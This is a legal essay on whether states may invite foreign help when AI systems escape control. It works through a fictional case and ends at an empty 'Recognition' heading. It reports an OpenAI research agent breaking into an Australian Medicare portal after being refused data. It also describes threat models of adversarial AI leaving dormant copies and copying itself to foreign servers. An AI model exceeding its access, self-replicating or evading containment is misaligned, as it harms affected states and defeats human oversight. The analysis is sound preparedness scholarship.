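# Intervention by invitation when an AI crisis incapacitates or compromises a government

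## Foreign help in an AI crisis and why consent matters

Intervention by invitation is armed or unarmed action by one state on the territory of another, at the request or with the consent of the authorities there. States in every region of the world have practised it, against military coups and secessionist rebels, and also for milder purposes such as guarding vital installations. Nolte (2011), in *Intervention by Invitation*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, writes that the phrase usually refers to foreign troops who enter an internal armed conflict at the government's invitation, and mentions non-military help only as a conceivable and less relevant extension. In a crisis that begins inside a computer system, non-military help probably matters more, because the government would need foreign engineers before foreign troops.

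In the crisis considered here, AI systems that a country depends on escape human control, and its government either cannot deal with them alone or can no longer function at all. No such crisis has happened, and there is no public record of a state inviting another in to stop an AI system. Any legal analysis therefore has to draw on texts written for other emergencies, past invitations that states disputed, and planning work that a few researchers have published since 2025.

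### What loss of control means

An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026. It defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and getting control back would be impossible or would cost an enormous amount. General-purpose systems, such as the models behind today's chatbots, can do many kinds of work. Many now run as agents, which means they issue commands, send messages and operate other software without a person approving each step.

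Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found so little agreement in the literature on what "loss of control" means that they proposed three degrees: "deviation", which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. Only the bounded kind raises a serious question about foreign help, because a government can handle a deviation by itself and extinction would leave no one to help.

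The cause of the crisis also matters, because it may affect how long foreign help is needed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the international report's definition and divides the recoverable cases in two. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. In an accidental case, people lose control for structural reasons: they have depended on the systems too long to run things without them, many agents interact faster than any human can follow, or the agents start coordinating in a way nobody designed. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand and can quickly reset, like the halts on a stock exchange. Adversarial cases call for deliberate escalation, with each step kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. This is because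 a contained system might have left dormant copies of itself on ordinary consumer devices, ready to restart when the precautions relax. A government that invites help against an adversarial system may therefore be agreeing to a long foreign presence, and it may not know at first which kind of case it faces.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the summer's incidents, records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. It says that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still found only "weak plausibility" for the scenarios, though it considered this enough to justify continued monitoring. Both assessments concern AI systems escaping human control, but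 a country can be badly harmed without that happening. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause enough disruption for people to lose control of things they care about, such as a food supply, even if the AI gains control of nothing. A state whose payments have stopped needs help whether or not a capable adversary caused the failure.

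### The rules that keep other states out

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force, or to threaten it, against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Most governments and lawyers read "force" as armed force. On that reading, the article covers a commando raid on a foreign data centre, even one with a good motive, but not a trade embargo.

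The rule of non-intervention also covers pressure without weapons, but only where the pressure is coercive and concerns matters a state may decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy. Nolte cites the classical formula, "dictatorial interference", which is hard to apply to foreign involvement that the government requested.

A plainer rule also applies, which is that a state may not exercise its powers on another's territory without permission. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied it in 1949 in the Corfu Channel case. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors, and the Royal Navy went back without Albania's consent to sweep the channel. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths, but it also held that the minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain had no right to enter, even though the mines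 had already killed its sailors and removing them would have made the channel safer for every ship. A neighbour that wants to switch off another country's runaway AI is in much the same position.

### Legal grounds for going in

The Security Council can authorise entry without asking the state concerned. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour with no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A threat to the peace does not require a hostile actor. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, though it authorised no force. An AI system out of control could plausibly qualify too. Getting the vote at all, let alone quickly, would be difficult because the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, and either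 country could veto it.

Article 51 of the Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to attackers that are not states. They argue that if an armed group attacks from a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it, the victim may strike the group there without that country's consent. The United States made this argument in 2014 for its air strikes on Islamic State in Syria; other governments reject it. The argument fits an AI crisis badly, because it requires an armed attack, and no court has decided whether software that acts for no human principal can carry one out. If the crisis is accidental, as when payment agents lock one another out of the system, there is no attack. Still, a government paralysed by an AI is clearly unable to act, and a frightened neighbour would surely cite that inability to justify using force.

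A state can plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation in order to avert a disaster. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set strict conditions for this plea in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the peril. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart. Lawyers generally count at least the ban on aggression among these norms. Necessity might therefore cover a neighbour that broke into a foreign server to stop a spreading fault, but it would hardly cover sending troops. A government would be rash to plan on necessity, since it only excuses what would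 otherwise be a wrong.

Humanitarian intervention is the use of force, without a Security Council mandate, to save a population from mass suffering. The United Kingdom has defended it in cases including Syria, while the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, rejected it in 2000, the year after NATO's air war over Kosovo. If a blackout were killing hospital patients, states would have some moral grounds to invoke the doctrine but very little legal basis.

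Consent is by far the most widely accepted ground for entering a country without a Security Council mandate. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice described intervention as "already allowable at the request of the government of a State", and it later applied the same rule in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Nolte found that even during the Cold War, when most states condemned both superpowers' interventions, the objectors almost never questioned that a government may invite foreign troops. Some limits of the principle are less clear, such as how far outsiders may join a full-scale civil war.

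The objectors questioned whether anyone had really issued an invitation. The Soviet Union claimed that Hungary had invited it in 1956, but a UN committee that investigated said that in so serious a matter there should be no uncertainty about whether a duly constituted government had made the request. When Soviet-led troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968, a Czechoslovak representative told the Security Council that they had crossed the border without the authorities' knowledge, and the Soviet Union changed its justification. The murder of Afghanistan's president two days after the 1979 invasion made it hard to believe that his government had asked for the troops. The United States took three days to settle its justification for intervening in Grenada in 1983. It first cited a power vacuum and a regional organisation's call for help. A day later Dominica said that Grenada's Governor-General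 had issued an invitation, and the day after that the United States listed this invitation as one factor in a "unique combination of circumstances".

Valid consent is agreement to a defined act, given freely, clearly and in time by someone entitled to bind the state. It is the only one of these grounds that requires the affected government to do something, and in an AI crisis the government may be unable to do it.

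### From advice to armed force

How much of this law applies to a helper depends on what the helper does, and none of it applies to advice. If a neighbour's specialists talk a ministry through a shutdown over the telephone, they exercise no power on foreign soil and the ministry can hang up, so they need only someone to listen.

Foreign engineers working on site need permission to enter the country. If they come as employees of the software vendor, a visa and a contract with the data centre's owner are usually enough. If they come as officials of another state, to do that state's work, they need the consent of the host state itself, even if the owner has agreed.

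The law is unsettled on remote operations, in which the neighbour's staff work from their own offices but enter computers in another country and change what those computers do. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids this, so such an operation is unlawful only if it amounts to prohibited intervention or to force. France takes the stricter view that unauthorised entry into its systems can by itself violate its sovereignty. This disagreement matters only if the neighbour acts without consent, because it would then be relying on the British view in a country that may hold the French one.

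Nobody disputes that officials of one state need consent, or one of the other grounds, to seize a data centre in another state or cut its power there. If soldiers do it, Article 2(4) applies as well. Many governments hold that a cyber operation also counts as force if its physical effects are like those of a bomb. The one exception is a neighbour that exports electricity, which can stop the export at its own end of the line without entering the other state or its systems. Stopping the export may still break a supply treaty, and doing so to extract a concession comes close to the coercion that the non-intervention rule forbids.

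Armed force needs consent, a Security Council mandate or a genuine case of self-defence. According to Nolte, state practice shows that invited troops may protect vital installations and transport routes, as Russian troops officially did in Tajikistan in the 1990s under agreements with its government. Guarding a data centre while others work inside it would be near the light end of military help, and fighting for control of the capital would be at the heavy end.

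Gruetzemacher ranks containment measures by severity. Class 0 measures disrupt a single data centre at most, and developers can carry them out without outside help. Class 1 extends to shutting down networks, denying computing power and coordinating an international response. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, which would harm perhaps billions of people. He wants Class 2 measures authorised at the highest political level, but does not say whose authorisation is needed when the infrastructure is in another country.

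Gruetzemacher leaves that gap deliberately. He writes that an incident may occur in a single state but that AI systems entrench themselves globally, so dealing with them will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. He then sets geopolitics outside the scope of his framework. He slightly overstates the choice, since a Security Council mandate can make entry lawful without the cooperation of the state concerned. But his forecast seems about right in practice, because without a mandate or consent, a state that acts on another's soil will usually be breaking the law or relying on an argument that others reject. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND, leaves a similar gap. It calls for better international coordination and reports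 that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a government willing to ask for help would have no agreed point at which to do it.

### The Medicare portal

The nearest thing to a real case so far is a small breach in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public material. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence, based on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said that the agent read parts of internal program files and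 settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server, and that the company found no evidence the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation, and apologises.

On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, this incident was a deviation, and it did not meet the international report's definition of loss of control. But the Australian government was slow to learn of it. OpenAI's security team had the incident on record by 12 August, after a review of past runs. On 10 September it sent an email to an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator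 nine days after the email was sent and three months after the break-in. For about a month of that time, OpenAI, a foreign company, knew about the break-in while the Australian state did not.

The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay and his promise that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The missed breach matters more for consent, because a state cannot ask for help against a threat it does not know about. If the agent had been doing serious damage, Australia could not have invited help during the three months it was unaware of the breach. Any foreign government that noticed the trouble first would have had to choose between telling Canberra and acting without its consent.

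Australia has since moved to shorten the wait. In November, Albanese accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The month before, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had told parliament that notification was still at their discretion. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A duty to report would address the month in which OpenAI knew and kept quiet, but not the weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently had not noticed either.

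### An invented case

No real crisis has tested these rules, so this section uses an invented one involving two fictional neighbouring states, Arvenia and Tolmark. Arvenia has an elected president whom everyone at home and abroad accepts, a cabinet that agrees with her, and a single data centre on the edge of the capital. AI agents there balance the power grid, settle bank and card payments, and sort and deliver the ministries' messages.

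One Tuesday morning the operators find that the agents no longer act on their commands. Most of the country still has electricity, but payments fail in bursts, and some ministry messages arrive twice or not at all. Nobody knows whether the cause is accidental or adversarial. The operators could cut the building's power, but that would also shut down grid control, payments and government communications, and Arvenia's staff have not run the grid by hand for six years. This is bounded loss of control, because Arvenia can end it, though only by accepting disruption it very much wants to avoid.

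Tolmark shares a power line with Arvenia and has begun to see disturbances on its own side. It offers three kinds of help. A dozen state engineers could work in the data centre alongside the local operators. A cyber unit in Tolmark could enter the machines over the network and suspend the agents one at a time. Two hundred soldiers could secure the building and disconnect it by hand.

In the base version, the president is well, free and fully informed, and she meets Tolmark's ambassador face to face so that no message has to pass through the data centre. She accepts the engineers for seventy-two hours, asks for the cyber unit to stand by, and declines the troops. The engineers may now cross the border and start work, but the cyber unit must wait until she tells it to act. A Tolmark soldier who crosses that afternoon breaks the law, even if he is on his way to disconnect the right machine.

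## What makes an invitation valid and how far it reaches

Whether the engineers work lawfully for the next three days depends on the president's agreement with Tolmark's ambassador, which took perhaps a minute. The governing rule is Article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which a state's valid consent to a given act by another state "precludes the wrongfulness of that act" towards the consenting state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law.

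Under the Commission's commentary on the articles, consent is valid only if the state gives it in time, actually expresses it, makes it clear, gives it freely, and gives it through someone with the authority to do so. *Intervention and Consent* (Lieblich, 2011) separates "substantive" questions, about who inside a country may speak for it, from "procedural" ones, about how consent passed between the host and the intervening state and whether it was genuine. Lieblich considers the procedural rules fairly firm, but cites a 2009 inquiry into the war in Georgia that called the law on the substantive questions chaotic.

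### The conditions

A state can consent before or during an act. (It can also consent years ahead by treaty, which raises separate problems.) Approval afterwards only waives the state's right to complain of a wrong that did occur. Suppose Tolmark's cyber unit enters Arvenian machines at noon and Arvenia's president approves at four. The unit acts lawfully from four o'clock, but its earlier actions remain wrongful, though the president may waive Arvenia's right to complain about them. Perisic (2019) states the rule more strictly and requires consent to precede the intervention.

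The state must also actually express its consent. The Commission ruled out consent that is "merely presumed" because the state would have agreed if asked. In an AI crisis, other states would be very tempted to presume consent. A neighbour could argue that a government that had lost its communications would want help, just as doctors assume that an unconscious patient would want treatment.

The commentary gives no reasons for rejecting presumed consent, but they are easy to supply. A doctor owes duties to the patient and can expect to answer for the treatment in court, whereas a neighbouring state has its own interests in the country it enters and often answers to no court. It would also be deciding for itself what the silent government wanted. In the Corfu Channel, Britain might have argued that any sensible Albanian government would want the mines gone, but Albania had refused permission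 to sweep its waters. Presumed consent would also make the plea of necessity almost pointless. The Commission wrote narrow conditions for states that must act without permission in a grave emergency, and no state would bother to meet them if it could presume permission. The rule against presuming consent is still harsh on a population whose government cannot reply.

A state can consent through conduct as well as words. In 1910 Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian nationalist whom the British were shipping to India for trial, escaped at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. An arbitral tribunal held the next year that France had implicitly consented through the gendarme's conduct. Such implied consent rests on something an official did, unlike presumed consent, which rests on a guess about what a government would have done. When a data centre server accepts a foreign engineer's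 password, no official has acted, so Arvenia's consent could only be presumed. Even if the law attributed the server's behaviour to Arvenia, that would not establish consent, because the Commission treats the authority to consent as a separate question from attribution, and nobody has authorised the server to admit another state.

Whether consent is clear is largely a question of proof, because under the Commission's articles a state that relies on a justification must establish it. Lieblich gives Iraq as an example of careful documentation. From June 2004 the Iraqi government recorded its consent to the American-led coalition in letters annexed to Security Council resolutions, and in 2008 it signed an agreement on the forces' withdrawal and their activities until then. But he also asks whether the original consent was genuine, since Iraq gave it under occupation. Even clear consent may not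 be free, and error, fraud, corruption or coercion can each invalidate it.

Who has the authority to consent depends on what the helper wants to do. For example, only the head of a diplomatic mission can let the host country's police into an embassy, and someone else must agree to a foreign military base. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, the Security Council heard arguments over whether a regional authority could consent to them or only the central government could. The Commission also thought it relevant whether the helper knew, or ought to have known, that the person who agreed lacked the power to do so. The director of Arvenia's data centre can probably admit a technician from the software vendor, but she would need the government's approval to admit engineers in Tolmark's state service. The president can admit both, and since Arvenia has no rival government, Tolmark does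 not need anyone else's consent.

### No prohibited force, or force with an excuse

*Use of Force* (2022), by a committee of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, calls it uncontested that consent can make foreign troops lawful, but there is less agreement about how. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter concerns force by one state against another. Corten, in a chapter on invited intervention and the Security Council, sets out the argument that an operation with the host's consent therefore falls outside the prohibition, so the helper has nothing to justify or excuse. The wording of Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility suggests instead that there is a breach in principle, which consent then excuses. Butchard holds that consent removes any "intervention" in the legal sense but that a use of force remains.

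The excuse theory has trouble with peremptory norms, because Article 26 of the Commission's articles allows no excuse for breaking one. If the whole ban on force is peremptory and consent is only an excuse, then no government could ever lawfully invite foreign soldiers, although governments have been doing so for decades. The Commission saw the problem and wrote that a state may validly consent to a foreign military presence "for a lawful purpose", and that consent can matter in applying certain peremptory norms. This comes close to conceding that there is no breach when a state consents. Defenders of the excuse theory can reply that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, so consent may excuse lesser uses of force. That is possible, but the argument Corten sets out needs fewer adjustments. The difficulty does not arise for Tolmark's engineers, because they use no force.

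The choice of theory could still decide a lawsuit. If Arvenia later sues over the soldiers' conduct and the AI has corrupted every record of what the president agreed to, the state that has the burden of proof on consent will lose. Tolmark has that burden if consent is an excuse, and Arvenia has it if lack of consent is part of the wrong itself.

Whether consent excuses a breach or means there was none may also affect compensation. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on an excuse must still pay for the material loss it caused, but that clause does not apply if the act was never a breach. The question also affects third countries, because Article 20 excuses an act only towards the state that consented, while every state has an interest in the ban on force. If consent is only an excuse, a third country could at least try to complain about soldiers whom Arvenia had invited.

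### What the Congo allowed Uganda to do

The fullest judicial treatment of the scope and withdrawal of an invitation is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Laurent-Désiré Kabila came to power in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 1997 on close terms with Uganda. He let Ugandan troops into the east of the country to fight rebels who were attacking Uganda across the border, and the Congo approved particular operations over the following year. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol under which their armies would "co-operate" on border security. As late as July 1998, the Congo authorised Ugandan units to move to Ntabi to fight the rebels.

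By that summer Kabila had fallen out with his foreign allies, especially Rwanda. On 28 July 1998 he published a statement ending the Rwandan military presence and, with it, the presence of "all foreign military forces in the Congo". Uganda argued that he had meant only the Rwandans, and that in any case the Congo could not withdraw its consent without formally denouncing the protocol. The International Court of Justice agreed that the statement was ambiguous. But it held that the Congo's consent predated the protocol and did not depend on it, so the Congo could withdraw it at any time without formalities. The Court found that the Congo had done so by 8 August at the latest, the closing day of a summit at Victoria Falls where the Congo had accused Uganda and Rwanda of invading.

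The Court gave more weight to the limits of the consent than to its end date. The Congo had accepted action against rebels on its eastern border, in particular to stop them from crossing it. Even if the consent had lasted much longer, it would have covered only that place and that purpose. Ugandan forces went well beyond both when they operated in the towns of Beni, Bunia and Watsa in August and at Kisangani on 1 September, and the Court found that the consent covered none of these operations.

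Without consent, Uganda had to rely on self-defence, and that claim failed. Its High Command had resolved in September 1998 to keep troops in the Congo to secure the country's "legitimate security interests", most of which concerned future dangers. A rebel group had carried out the earlier attacks, and the Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved. It added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate to cross-border raids. According to McGuinness (2006), *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the Court found that Uganda's activities from August 1998 to June 2003 violated the ban on aggressive force as well as human rights and humanitarian law.

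Uganda also claimed that the Congo had renewed its consent in July 1999, when both signed a ceasefire agreement at Lusaka. The agreement required foreign forces to stay where they were until an orderly withdrawal, due 180 days after signature. The Court rejected Uganda's claim because the Congo had agreed on how the troops would leave without accepting that they had any right to be there. The one exception was a later agreement, signed at Luanda, that authorised a Ugandan presence in the Ruwenzori Mountains on the border.

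If Arvenia's president tells the engineers to leave, they must leave, even if they are halfway through the work and she says it in a corridor. If she wants them to stay another day for a safe handover, she should say that she consents to the extra day. The International Law Association's committee applies the law on force to troops who overstay a withdrawn invitation, even if they never fire a shot. Engineers who overstayed would break the lesser rule against exercising state powers on foreign soil, as would engineers who left on time but kept a way to access the machines.

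### What a government cannot license

A state cannot release another from a peremptory norm, so its consent to torture or genocide has no legal effect. Cases are harder when a government invites force that is lawful in some circumstances but not in others.

*Consent Is Not Enough* (Hathaway, Crootof and colleagues, 2016) starts from the rule that a state may treat its struggle with an armed group as an armed conflict only once the violence is intense enough. Only then may it kill members of the group simply because they are fighters. The paper's example is the armed occupation of a wildlife refuge in Oregon in 2016. The US government could have used force there within the limits of police and human rights law, but President Obama could not lawfully have ordered a drone strike, and so could not have invited Canada to carry one out. Both the host and the helper must therefore work out for themselves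 which body of law applies, and the helper may not treat the invitation as unlimited permission to use force. An earlier Just Security article on the same subject, *The Law of Consent-Based Interventions*, mentions "goodwill" strikes by the United States against targets that Pakistan had selected.

In *A Dangerous Legal Loophole* (Just Security, 2026), Crootof applied the argument to current events. In March 2026 the United States began joint operations with Ecuador against organised crime, and soon afterwards announced that it had taken part in a strike on a drug camp, which turned out to be a dairy farm. Guatemala agreed to a similar partnership in May, then denied that it had permitted strikes on its soil. In June a joint operation with Venezuela killed Héctor Rusthenford Guerrero Flores, leader of the gang Tren de Aragua. In Venezuela's case even the validity of the consent is in question,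 because the United States had removed the country's head of state and President Trump had said "We're in charge".

Crootof's main objection would hold even if all these governments had consented freely. Outside an armed conflict, officials may kill anyone, including a gang leader, only as a last resort against a grave or imminent threat to life. A government that may not execute a criminal without trial cannot ask an ally to do it. She concedes that the facts are incomplete and that the violence in Ecuador might amount to an armed conflict, but she finds no sign that anyone in the US administration has checked.

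A defender of the operations could reply that she asks too much of consent. In the view of the International Law Association's committee, consent mainly settles whether foreign forces may be in the country at all. It cannot set aside humanitarian law or human rights law, which still limit whom those forces may kill. Killing a gang leader may therefore be unlawful without voiding the invitation or making the operation an attack on the host state.

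This reply seems right about the invitation, and Crootof accepts that valid consent answers the Charter's ban on force. But it gives less protection to people the intervening forces might harm. The committee adds that human rights law binds the forces "when applicable", and states dispute how far their human rights duties apply abroad. If a helper denies having such duties outside its borders, and the host's duties do not limit what the host can permit, those people may have little protection. Crootof closes this gap by holding the helper to the host's human rights obligations. According to *Military Intervention by Consent and Its Relationship to International Human Rights Law*, both consenting and intervening states seem to have ignored or avoided the subject.

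In Arvenia the principle would apply to less violent acts than drone strikes. If the president needs a court order to read citizens' bank payments, she cannot give the payment records to Tolmark's analysts without one. She also cannot authorize them to cut off a hospital's electricity if she may not do so herself. She can still ask Tolmark for skills that her own staff lack, which is the usual reason for an invitation, because the principle concerns what her government may legally do.

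### Benin's two requests

A recent invitation shows how a government can quickly put some of these limits in writing. On 7 December 2025, soldiers appeared on Benin's national television and claimed to have removed President Patrice Talon. Nigerian fighter jets took over Benin's airspace, and the coup collapsed within hours. Wahab, in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, quotes the Nigerian presidency's account of two requests from Benin's government. One, a note from the foreign ministry, asked for immediate air support to defend "constitutional order" and protect the public. The other asked for Nigerian aircraft for surveillance and rapid intervention "under Benin-led coordination". Benin also asked for ground troops, but "strictly for missions approved by the Beninese Command authority", to protect constitutional institutions and contain armed groups.

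By Nigeria's account, this invitation largely meets the Commission's conditions. Benin's government made the request before the jets came, through a ministry that was still working for the president. The note described the tasks so broadly that a pilot could do almost anything in the name of constitutional order. The terms for ground troops were much tighter. Even once they were in the country, Nigerian soldiers needed Beninese approval for each mission, so Benin could control the operation without having to predict what it would involve. That is about the best arrangement an inviting government can make when it does not yet know what it is facing.

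The quoted passages contain no end date and no limit on numbers or weapons. The state that relied on the invitation released them while answering rumours that France had ordered the strikes. Wahab concludes that the operation was lawful as intervention by invitation, and also cites a regional treaty that lets the West African bloc ECOWAS intervene against coups. The conclusion is probably correct, but the full text of both requests would make it more certain.

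### An invitation for Arvenia

Arvenia's president has more time to write an invitation than Benin's government had, but the help needed is harder to describe. "Help us regain control" would be a clear enough request, but it would set no useful limit on what the invited state may do. Nobody has published an invitation for a crisis of this kind, so the one below is invented, as is the case itself.

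> The Government of Arvenia consents only to the following acts by Tolmark. Up to twelve unarmed engineers in Tolmark's service may work inside the data centre on the edge of the capital, but they may enter no other site. They may suspend or isolate the AI agents that balance the grid, settle payments and handle ministry messages. They may change no other system, and they may leave no software or means of access behind. They may read the agents' instructions, logs and program files. If they need to see a payment record or a ministry message, an Arvenian official with the legal power to open it will do so. They may take no data and no copy of an agent out of the building. They may interrupt payments for up to six hours a day, and ministry messages for as long as the work requires. They may not interrupt grid control until Arvenian staff confirm that they can run the grid by hand, and they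 may never cut off a hospital. The director of the data centre commands the work and approves each suspension beforehand. If the engineers cannot reach her or her deputy, they must stop and leave the agents as they are. Tolmark's cyber unit may prepare, but it may not enter any computer in Arvenia without a further written consent. Tolmark's soldiers may not cross the border. Arvenia pays for any damage that the engineers cause while they keep to these terms. This consent ends at noon on Friday, or earlier if the President withdraws it, and only she can extend it, in writing.

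The outage clause would be the hardest to draft, because on the first morning nobody can say how long the country can do without payments, and six hours is a guess. If six hours is too short, the engineers must ask the person named in the command clause for more time. The director is a better choice for that role than a minister across town, because the engineers can walk to her office if the telephones fail. Telling them to stop when they cannot reach anyone is still risky, since an agent may do its worst damage while they wait. The president could accept that risk or list one or two emergency steps that the engineers may take on their own.

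She should also mark which terms limit the consent and which are only promises. The Commission gives the example of a visiting force that fails to pay the agreed rent for its facilities, which breaches the agreement but does not make the force an army of occupation. An engineer who enters a second building exceeds Arvenia's consent, while one who files a daily report late probably does not. The words "and to no others" at the top help make this distinction clear, as does leaving minor housekeeping rules out of the document.

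Seventy-two hours may be too short if the cause is adversarial, given Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies. An open-ended invitation would solve that, but Arvenia would have to argue later about when the permission ended, as the Congo did. It seems better to have Arvenia request each extension, as Iraq's government did for the coalition's mandate. The president and the ambassador should sign on paper, each keep a copy, and send another to the Security Council, so that neither government needs to rely on records that have passed through the data centre.

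### Copies in other countries

Suppose that on Wednesday the engineers find that some of the agents have copied themselves to a rented server in a third country. The president can add the server to the list of systems, but this will have no legal effect in the third country, because under Article 20 her consent excuses Tolmark only towards Arvenia. Where an act needs the consent of several states, the agreement of one does not excuse it towards the others.

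The Commission illustrates this with the customs union that Austria and Germany planned in 1931. Austria's consent could not have excused Germany, because Germany had promised all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles that it would respect Austrian independence. Arvenia is in an even weaker position, because owning the agents would give it no authority over the territory where they run. If Tolmark's cyber unit broke into the server, it would be doing so in a country that had not consented, and that country might share France's view of such intrusions.

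Arvenia has some lawful options. It can close an account that it rents itself, though this will not help if the agents opened theirs in another name. It can ask the company that owns the server to switch it off, which the company may do without any state's permission. It can also ask the third country's government to act or to issue its own invitation. If the copies have reached ten countries, Arvenia and Tolmark may need agreement from all ten governments, and each can refuse or set different limits.

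## Which authority counts as the government

Asking ten governments for permission is slow, but Arvenia's diplomats would know whom to ask. Diplomats dealing with a country in crisis may not know who can give permission on its behalf. If payments fail in Arvenia for a week and a general or a defeated candidate announces that he is now in charge, Tolmark could receive two invitations, or an invitation from one claimant and a refusal from the other.

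### Why a government may invite and its opponents may not

In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued. In its 1986 judgment the International Court of Justice rejected the American plea of collective self-defence and then considered whether anything else could justify the intervention. It held in paragraph 246 that a request from the contras, if they had made one, would not justify it, because a government may ask another state to intervene but an opposition group may not.

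The Court reasoned that little would remain of the ban on intervention if requests from the opposition counted as well as those from the government, because any state could then intervene "at any moment" in another's affairs. Almost every country has an opposition, and a state that wants to intervene can usually find a member willing to request help.

The rule therefore works only if one authority at a time holds the right to invite. If a faction could get that right by calling itself the government, the ban would be as empty as the Court feared. But paragraph 246 is no help in telling a government from a faction. Fox (2023), in *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War*, notes that the United States had not raised the question of who governed Nicaragua, so the Court did not have to say what makes a government. (Lawyers also dispute whether the right survives a full civil war, when supporters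 of "negative equality" think outsiders may help neither side.)

Hafner (2009) discusses effectiveness, recognition and democratic legitimacy as ways to identify who may request intervention, in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, a report to the Institut de Droit International, an academy of international lawyers. In an ordinary country, all three criteria identify the same person.

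### Effective control

Under the effective control test, the government is whoever controls the country's territory and institutions, however they came to power. Wippman gives three reasons for the test in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*. Other states cannot ignore the people who run a country, even if they disapprove of them. Outsiders can observe control without judging who deserves it, which leaves them less room to intervene on behalf of a favourite. And a government that controls the population probably corresponds, at least roughly, to the political community it claims to represent.

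The classic authority for the test is the Tinoco arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's Secretary of War, overthrew the president. He held an election, issued a new constitution and governed until he left the country in August 1919. The restored government annulled his contracts, including a British company's oil concession, and refused to honour 998,000 colones in notes that the Royal Bank of Canada held. Britain had never recognised Tinoco's government, but argued that it had been the only one in Costa Rica and had administered the whole country peacefully, with the people's acquiescence. Costa Rica replied that Tinoco had ruled in breach of its 1871 constitution, and that Britain could not rely on a government it had refused to recognise.

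The arbitrator was William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States and a former president. Taft (1923), in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*, quoted the jurist John Bassett Moore, who wrote that foreign powers deal with a de facto government once there is "reasonable assurance of its permanence". Moore also required the people to acquiesce in its ability to maintain itself and to carry out its duties at home and abroad. Taft found that Tinoco's government qualified. According to the law students' digest Casebriefs, he held that a government which has established itself and maintains a peaceful administration need not conform to the previous constitution. Nor does it lose its status because other states refuse to recognise it. (The British claims then largely failed for other reasons.)

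This could reward coups, since a colonel could seize the palace and invite foreign troops the next day to keep him there. Moore's requirement of permanence partly addresses this problem. Taft knew in 1923 that Tinoco had lasted two and a half years, but a colonel who took power the day before cannot show that he will last. Until he can, the old government is presumed to continue. Fox reports that the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, writing in 1986, thought this presumption covered even governments that had lost territory to rebels.

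Under the effective control test, a colonel who seizes power and keeps it for two years acquires the right to invite foreign intervention. Defenders of the test accept this because the alternative is to let foreign governments decide which rulers are bad enough to ignore.

The test is harder to defend when governments most want to use it, since they tend to ask for troops when their control is slipping. Doswald-Beck favoured a ban on military help to governments in civil wars, because during the Cold War no international body could check whether an invitation was genuine. Hafner records Nolte's criticism that she had examined too few cases. Christopher Le Mon, who tested the effective control rule against civil wars in a 2003 article, thought the right to call for help was still useful in a world that "lacks effective multilateral security guarantees". Le Mon's view seems the better one for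 an AI crisis, because the government may need help within hours and there may be no rebel movement whose political choice the help would override.

### Recognition

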